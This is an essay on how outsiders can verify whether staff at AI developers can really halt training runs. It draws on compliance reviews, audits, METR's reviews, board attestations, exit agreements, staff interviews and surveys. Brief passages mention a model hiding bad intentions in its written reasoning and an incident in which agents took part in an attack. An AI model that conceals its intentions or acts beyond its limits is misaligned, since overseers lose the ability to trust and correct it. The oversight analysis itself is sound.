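In a compliance review, an independent outsider assesses whether a developer is following its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues (2025) argue in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that such reviews can improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect drawbacks, including expense, security risks and damage to the company's reputation, but think practices borrowed from other industries can partly reduce them.

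"Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" divides the design of a review into six choices: who reviews, what information the reviewer can use, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, how the findings should affect development, and when to review. It describes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each. For a halt right, the choices about information, disclosure and timing matter most. The reviewer needs the logs as well as the policy documents, the public needs to learn about overrides, and reviews have to happen often enough to catch a change of leadership.

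However, a compliance review can test only what the framework contains. None of the three frameworks described earlier appears to give ordinary staff a halt right, so a developer could get a perfect score on a comprehensive review even if nobody below the chief executive could stop anything.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for the industry and the next one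 up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

How much weight an auditor's statement about halts deserves depends on the audit's level of assurance. At a low level, an auditor who reports "no overrides" may mean only that the company supplied a list and the list had none. An auditor reporting the same thing at the highest level would need to have looked for overrides that the company had hidden. Nobody has yet audited an AI developer to that standard, and it may not be feasible for some time.

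### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR has publicly reviewed Anthropic more often than any other outside body. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of the company's risk reports in March, May, October and November 2026, and a three-week test of its systems for monitoring AI agents. None of the titles is about who can stop work. The reviews are still the best guide to what an outsider could find out about halts, because they show what access Anthropic has granted and on what terms.

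METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, including that training had not pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest, so a board that had signed it would have attested to a doubtful claim in good faith. The problem came to light only because METR asked a follow-up question.

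METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing went into its models, and it could interview only one employee to test the checklist answers. It recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, so that claims of finding no worrying incidents would be more convincing. The same practice would make claims of finding no overrides more convincing.

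Reviewers can also change what a company publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review, anticipating changes to the public report.

Redactions limit what readers can learn from these documents. For its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted, except where noted. Readers of that report can follow most of its argument.

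Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the November review, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

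METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk. It had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, while Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let lawmakers read the redacted material.

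An outside reader of the private text can also catch a public sentence that is accurate but incomplete. In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company plausibly exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic had some defence, since 1.97 is less than two and it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the number was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk from the July models was low but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

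A statement that nobody overrode a halt could be just as misleading if executives had talked engineers out of ordering any.

Omitted evidence is harder to notice than redacted evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions in the February report, but the report relied substantially on evidence it did not include. A reviewer of halts should therefore report which records the company's account omits, as well as which lines it redacts.

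Commercial secrecy justifies redacting a halt record less than it justifies redacting research data. A rival gains little from learning that a junior engineer stopped a large run in March and it stayed stopped for nine days. Exact dates and chip counts might reveal a training schedule, but the reviewer could publish ranges instead.

### When the board has been told the wrong thing

The main objection to board statements is that directors attest to what managers have told them, which may be incomplete or wrong. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show* that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had on several occasions given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

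*The Optimist* (2025), journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, gives a more specific example. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that the company's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the joint board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and OpenAI's independent directors found out about the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor.

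OpenAI rejected the broader criticism through Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board. He replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's brief dismissal and concluded that it was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Toner had voted to remove him and has an interest in justifying that vote. But the law firm's conclusion is about why the board dismissed Altman, and the board could have been poorly informed about safety even if it dismissed him for other reasons. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't tell what it found about the information directors received.

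If Hagey's account is right, a board that relied on the chief executive's word in late 2022 could have attested in good faith to three safety approvals, two of which did not exist. One director found the error by requesting documents.

The objection can be put in numbers. A board whose company has only a nominal halt right might sign a favourable attestation because managers have misled it, with probability d, or because it knows the truth and signs anyway, with probability l:

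P(sign | nominal) = d + (1 − d) × l

Suppose 80% of boards with a real right would sign, d is 50% and l is 10%. The chance that a board with a nominal right signs is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.55 ≈ 1.5. Harsher penalties might cut l to 1%, but the ratio would rise only to about 1.6, because a director who believes a false statement has no reason to fear signing it. If directors examined the records themselves and d fell to 10%, the ratio would be about 4.2 with l still at 10%.

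These figures are invented, but the comparison would hold for any company where the board is more likely to be misinformed than to lie. Penalties can still help indirectly, because a director who could go to prison for a careless signature would ask for more documents, which lowers d. SB 53 doesn't give directors that personal incentive.

### Access that would confirm a halt record

A reviewer who wanted to check the invented attestation above would need different records for each claim.

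| Claim | Records that would confirm it | What the records could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ordered 14 halts | Alerts, pages to staff on duty and messages about stopping | Objections that people made only aloud |
| Work stopped in all 14 cases | The computer system's own log of when each run stopped | Copies of a model running outside that system |
| Executives restarted two runs early | Restart logs, with names, and the dates when safety reviews finished | An engineer whom a manager persuaded to withdraw a halt |
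| The board examined the logs | Board papers and minutes | Whether directors understood them |

The reviewer should check that each halt on the company's list appears in the logs, and that each suspicious stop or restart in the logs appears on the list. Financial auditors also test in both directions, because checking the books against supporting records can reveal an invented sale but not a debt that was left out of the books. The reviewer can't do the second check if the company shows them only its list.

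A random sample can easily miss rare events. Suppose that large runs restarted 400 times in a year, mostly after hardware faults, and that four of the restarts were overrides. A reviewer who examined 60 restarts at random would have about a 52% chance of missing all four overrides. Reviewing all 400 would be safer and is feasible. At 15 minutes each, it would take 100 hours, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,100 working hours that METR's team spent at Anthropic this autumn.

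The reviewer also needs to talk to staff whom the company has not picked, and to attend some decisions as they happen.

Anthropic's policy already contains some suitable terms for reviewers. They must have no financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and they may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic has to hold a review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, although the Trust can also ask for one. The policy lists the topics for review as the quality of the report's information and reasoning, points of disagreement, and ways to reduce risk. A reviewer who kept to those topics might never examine a restart log.

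Security is the best argument against wider access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reduce the risk by having reviewers read the logs on its premises and take away only their notes. Halt records don't contain the models themselves, which would also help.

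A developer may still refuse to show some records. The reviewer should have the right to publish a list of what it asked for and didn't get, just as METR could disclose that redactions existed. If a company shows its restart logs for small runs but withholds them for its ten largest, the list would let readers draw their own conclusions without seeing the logs.

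## What current and former staff can tell outsiders

Staff who were present can describe objections that people raised only aloud, which a reviewer would not find in the restart logs. Their testimony is therefore often the best evidence of how a halt right works when nobody is keeping a record. But outsiders hear from very few of these staff, and those few are seldom typical.

### What only insiders know

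Staff sometimes decide against requesting a halt. An engineer might draft a message asking to stop a run, then delete it because she remembers how her manager reacted to the last one. No log or count will include that message, but it is directly relevant to how likely staff are to invoke the right when they notice a danger.

Other disputes end informally. A team leader might tell an executive over lunch that a release isn't safe yet, and the executive might delay it by a week and cite scheduling as the reason. The developer would record no use of the halt right, even though the team leader got the delay. Staff testimony can therefore improve an outsider's opinion of a developer as well as damage it.

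Insiders may also know why a halt ended. A log can record that an engineer restarted her own run after a 40-minute halt, but perhaps only she and the vice-president who called her know that he told her to. Her colleagues also see what happens to her over the following year. If she loses her place on the next big project, they may conclude that she was punished for the halt, whatever reason the company gives. An interviewer who talks to her a week after the halt will miss these later events.

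### Why witnesses can mislead

Staff who think their company ignores danger are more likely to quit, and former staff with a story to tell are more likely to answer a journalist. Someone who stopped a run without any trouble has little reason to call a reporter. Both tendencies make a developer look worse than it is.

A grievance can lead a witness to exaggerate, or to remember only the worst days. But being overruled is itself a good reason for a grievance. Engineers whom an executive overruled may leave angry, so an outsider who ignores angry witnesses may ignore the people who saw an override. Checking what they describe is better than guessing at their motives.

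Loyalty and money mostly discourage staff from speaking candidly. Many current staff hold shares they will lose if the company dismisses them before a set date. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, some of whom also have favourable share terms and considerable freedom to speak publicly. Such a researcher can risk annoying an executive, but an engineer on night duty, who is more likely to have to stop a run, may not be able to. The candour of famous researchers is therefore weak evidence of what that engineer would do.

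Former staff may also describe a company that has since changed. Anyone who left OpenAI before August 2026 never worked under its 30-minute rule on alerts. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes an anonymous former senior employee on Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI had moved out of his safety role. The employee recalled that Mądry was at one point the only person in such a role "who was empowered at all". This bears unusually directly on who could halt work, but it concerns OpenAI in 2024, it describes no particular decision, and readers can't tell how much the speaker saw.

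### Exit agreements

Some former staff have signed contracts that forbid them to reveal company information or criticise their old employer, so outsiders can learn much less from their silence. Suppose ten former staff would know about any override, and each would speak publicly about it with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. If an override happened, the chance that all ten would stay silent is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%, so their silence is good evidence that there was none. If contracts cut each person's probability of speaking to 3%, the chance that all ten would stay silent rises to 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%, and their silence is almost no evidence.

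In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and was ready to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then reported that documents bearing his signature gave the company similar powers. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

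The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI developers signed an open letter asking companies to stop enforcing such promises against people who warn about risks (reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

Anthropic had also used some of these terms. McCandlish, a cofounder, wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied them to earned shares but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. He added that the company was removing them and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. A former employee replied that their agreement had explicitly forbidden them to reveal its existence, though Anthropic had since released them from it.

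Neither dispute was about a halt, but both show why an outsider can't treat the silence of people who left before mid-2024 as a sign that nobody overrode them. An interviewer should ask each witness what they have signed. US nuclear rules forbid employment agreements that discourage staff from taking safety concerns to the regulator. SB 53 gives some AI staff similar protection when they go to the authorities, but not when they talk to a journalist.

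### A biased sample

Suppose 400 people have worked on a developer's training runs in the past two years. At some point, 32 of the 320 who are still there and 28 of the 80 who have left wanted to stop a run but gave in to a manager. The true share of staff who gave in is 60 out of 400, or 15%.

A journalist contacts all 80 former employees. Half of the 28 who gave in to a manager agree to talk, and so do a quarter of the other 52. The journalist interviews 27 people, 14 of whom gave in. The company objects and offers interviews with 20 current employees it chose, one of whom has a similar story. A third interviewer draws 60 names at random from the full list of 400 and persuades 45 of them to talk.

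| Who the interviewer hears from | People | Gave in to a manager | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former staff who agree to talk | 27 | 14 | 52% |
| Current staff chosen by the company | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Random sample, without the refusals | 45 | 6 | 13% |

The journalist could write that most of the people interviewed had dropped a halt under pressure, and the company could reply that 95% had not. Both statements would be true, but both figures would be far from 15%.

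Of the 60 people in the random sample, 15 refused to take part, and 6 of the other 45 had given in to a manager. Before allowing for sampling error, the share among all 60 is therefore between 10% (6/60), if none of those who refused had given in, and 35% (21/60), if all of them had. Leaving out the refusals makes the result look far more precise than it is.

### How to interview staff

The interviewer needs a list of everyone who has worked on training, testing or releases in the past two years, including contractors and people who have left. The company supplies the list, but the interviewer checks it against duty rosters for missing names and then draws the sample. The sample has to include people who stayed, because they include most of those who halted work and suffered no harm, as well as those who gave in and said nothing.

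Questions about particular events should come before questions about opinions. "Is this a safe company?" invites a speech, and once a witness has made it, they may choose memories to fit. These questions are harder to answer with a slogan:

- When did you, or someone near you, last think that a run, an internal use or a release should stop?
- Who said so, to whom, and how soon?
- Who made the decision, and what happened to the work over the next day?
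- If the work stopped, what had changed by the time it resumed?
- What is the person who objected doing now?

After that, it is reasonable to ask whether the witness would do the same again.

For each important event, the interviewer should look for a second witness or a document. The best second witness is usually someone who wanted the work to continue. If both witnesses agree that an engineer ordered a halt on a Tuesday and that work resumed on Wednesday, it matters much less if they disagree about whether the danger was real. Two colleagues who heard the story from the same engineer count as one witness. A message or calendar entry from the time is often better than either witness's account, since nobody wrote it for the interviewer.

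The interviewer should also count events separately from people, because the 14 former employees in the example might be describing 14 different runs or one bad week on a single run.

The published result should include how many people the interviewer approached, how many never replied, how many refused, and how many of those gave a contract as the reason. The company shouldn't learn who took part. If it has to approve each interview, managers can work out who said what, and cautious staff will say only what a manager would want to read.

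### Anonymous surveys

An anonymous survey can reach all 400 people in an afternoon, and answering one takes less courage than giving an interview. But nobody can ask follow-up questions, and the usual surveys, called "perception surveys", measure feelings by asking how far staff agree with statements such as "safety is just as important as production". Staff should disagree with that statement whether they think safety matters more than production or less, so disagreement doesn't show which they believe.

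Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, warns companies against relying on such surveys. Its *Human Factors* (2020) concludes that they do not reliably predict safety outcomes, particularly major accidents. Researchers have typically found a correlation of about 0.3 between survey scores and injury rates, which would mean that scores account for only about 9% of the variation in injuries (0.3²). Injury rates are themselves a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

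The regulator's main example is Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian platform that had a gas blowout on the seabed in 2004. A survey a year earlier had found rigorous risk assessments, compliance with rules and good communication about safety. Investigators later found the opposite on each point. The survey had listed several of the accident's causes as strengths, though one case can't show how often surveys fail.

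NOPSEMA also describes an invented company where every employee agrees in a survey that they may stop work they consider unsafe. But incident reports show that staff kept production going during several leaks. Interviews reveal that the plant is hard to restart, shutdowns reduce everyone's bonus, onshore executives press for a quick restart, and the company once fired a technician for stopping production during a leak. The survey result is accurate because staff do have the right on paper, so an outsider should expect a perfect score on that question even when the right is only nominal.

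A survey of AI staff could instead ask how many times in the past year they thought work should stop, and how many times they said so. If the answers add up to 50 and 20, staff objected 40% of the times they thought work should stop. The true rate is probably lower, because people like to think of themselves as good employees, as NOPSEMA points out, and may forget the times they saw a hazard and did nothing. Staff also can't report dangers they never recognised, which was the larger problem for the crew surveyed on Deepwater Horizon.

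### How the nuclear regulator judges willingness to speak

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects every plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", where staff feel free to raise concerns with managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. It judges this by more than survey scores. When inspectors review how a plant finds and fixes problems, they ask workers in interviews whether they would raise a concern and whether anything has made them reluctant to. They also look at the plant's problem reports and its confidential channel for complaints, and the NRC receives other complaints directly from workers.

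If the NRC is worried by what it finds, it can publish a "chilling effect letter" asking the plant's owner to explain the problem and how the owner will fix it. In March 2016 it sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority about the Watts Bar plant. Operators there did not feel free to raise concerns, and some thought managers outside the control room had too much influence over decisions inside it. This is close to evidence about a halt right, because these operators can shut down a reactor.

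The NRC also separates two questions that outsiders tend to merge: whether an employer illegally punished a particular worker, and whether the remaining staff have become afraid to speak. The first can take investigators years to settle. Staff can become afraid even if the employer did nothing wrong, and the NRC can ask a plant to deal with that fear before anyone has settled the first question. No regulator routinely interviews staff at AI developers in this way.

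### What the EU code asks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security asks the developers of the most capable models to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of one. In these examples, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they know how to raise concerns and are comfortable doing so, and they use the internal reporting channels and get a proper response. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

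The survey item has the weakness that NOPSEMA identified. The item on reporting channels is better because it concerns what staff and managers do. But these items are examples rather than a checklist, and none of them is a right to stop work. A developer could satisfy all of them by letting staff complain freely and having managers respond, without ever stopping a run.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

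Much of the testimony from AI developers concerns culture in this broad sense. OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, is a harder case. OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called it a "breach of trust".

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives each side's account of the dismissals. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted when she asked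 them to remove it. In a joint letter, the three dismissed staff members denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and said that current staff were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

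Korbak and Wang are first-hand witnesses to what managers told them, though each has an obvious grievance. Wang's warning that others who raise concerns "could be next" and Balesni's account of the motive are both inferences. OpenAI may have a good case but be unable to publish it without exposing private information. An outside reviewer could test that case by reading the policy and the messages, and by checking whether OpenAI had dismissed other staff for similar breaches.

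None of the three is known to have tried to stop a run or a release, so the case is not direct evidence about a halt right. It matters because staff who saw the dismissals could become less willing to order a halt. With the earlier example's invented figures, if the dismissals lowered from 0.5 to 0.4 the chance that someone who notices a danger orders a halt, the chance of a halt that holds would fall from 0.22 to 0.17. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, as long as its staff didn't believe them.

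Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers an earlier dispute of the same kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. He was not trying to halt anything either. But if his account is right, OpenAI reprimanded an employee for bypassing his managers, which an engineer who calls an unpopular halt might also need to do.

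### Two resignations

David Robinson left OpenAI voluntarily. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. He called his former colleagues smart and well-meaning, but thought the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

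Robinson seems a fairly good witness. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) notes that he was not a programmer and joined as a sceptic of both AI's promoters and its doomsayers, though he may have absorbed some of the company's assumptions in his three years there. His published criticism concerns general culture. A company can evidently be in too much of a hurry and still stop a release, since in the same week, as Constantin also reports, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra that had failed its safety tests.

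Someone in Robinson's job could probably say much more about halts than he has. An interviewer could ask, for each of the 12 launches, whether anyone wanted to postpone it, who decided, and whether a safety report changed the date.

Jacob Coxon, who had researched pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but their reach doesn't make them stronger evidence.

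According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that safety work at both companies is inadequate to the pressure on it, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Coxon did not claim that the work was fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

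Because Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and was admitting something awkward for his employer, his reply is good evidence that people there take the danger seriously, but not that any of them could stop a run. Coxon's point about rivals is more relevant because it gives a reason someone who noticed a danger might not use the halt right. Anthropic makes much the same argument in its policy to explain why it no longer promises to pause alone. But Coxon described no halt that anyone proposed, dropped or overrode, and what he knows about OpenAI dates from before he moved to Anthropic.

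A single public resignation should barely change an outsider's estimate. Suppose a developer has a real halt right and 2,000 staff, each with a 0.2% chance of quitting publicly over safety in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%. If the right were nominal and each person were three times as likely to quit, the chance would be almost 100%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.02. Twelve resignations in a year would be stronger evidence that the right is nominal, because a developer with a real right would average about four, but a detailed account of one override could be stronger evidence than all twelve.

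### METR's access to staff

The terms a company sets also affect what its staff can tell a reviewer. After the Hugging Face attack, METR argued that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months and that investigators should be able to interview staff (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

The investigation at OpenAI was much shorter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discloses that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist worked on the company's premises over a total of six days. OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work, but the version of the report on Redwood's website (Wijk et al., 2026) gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end before OpenAI discovered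 its models' part in the attack, so even a candid employee answering only about those dates could not have described how the company decided to stop.

Senator Blumenthal's office, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the review and limited other access. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Both statements can be true, because a company that chooses which week investigators examine has less need to redact their findings.

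Korbak's later dismissal may affect the next review at OpenAI more than any written term. A reviewer needs employees to answer follow-up questions without first asking a lawyer. If staff believe that Korbak, METR's main contact, lost his job for talking to METR, they may answer only what the reviewer asks, or leave the questions to someone else.

Anthropic has offered METR broader terms for an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to extend it, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can also examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic will let its employees share confidential information. That permission should remove most of the legal risk of speaking to METR, but employees may still worry about what their managers will think. It also matters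 who picks the employees. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with "key employees", who may not include the engineers on night duty.

Both investigations are mainly about what the models did, so METR may never ask who wanted to stop the tests. With the access Anthropic has promised, METR could ask the staff who ran them when each person first thought the tests should stop and whom they told.
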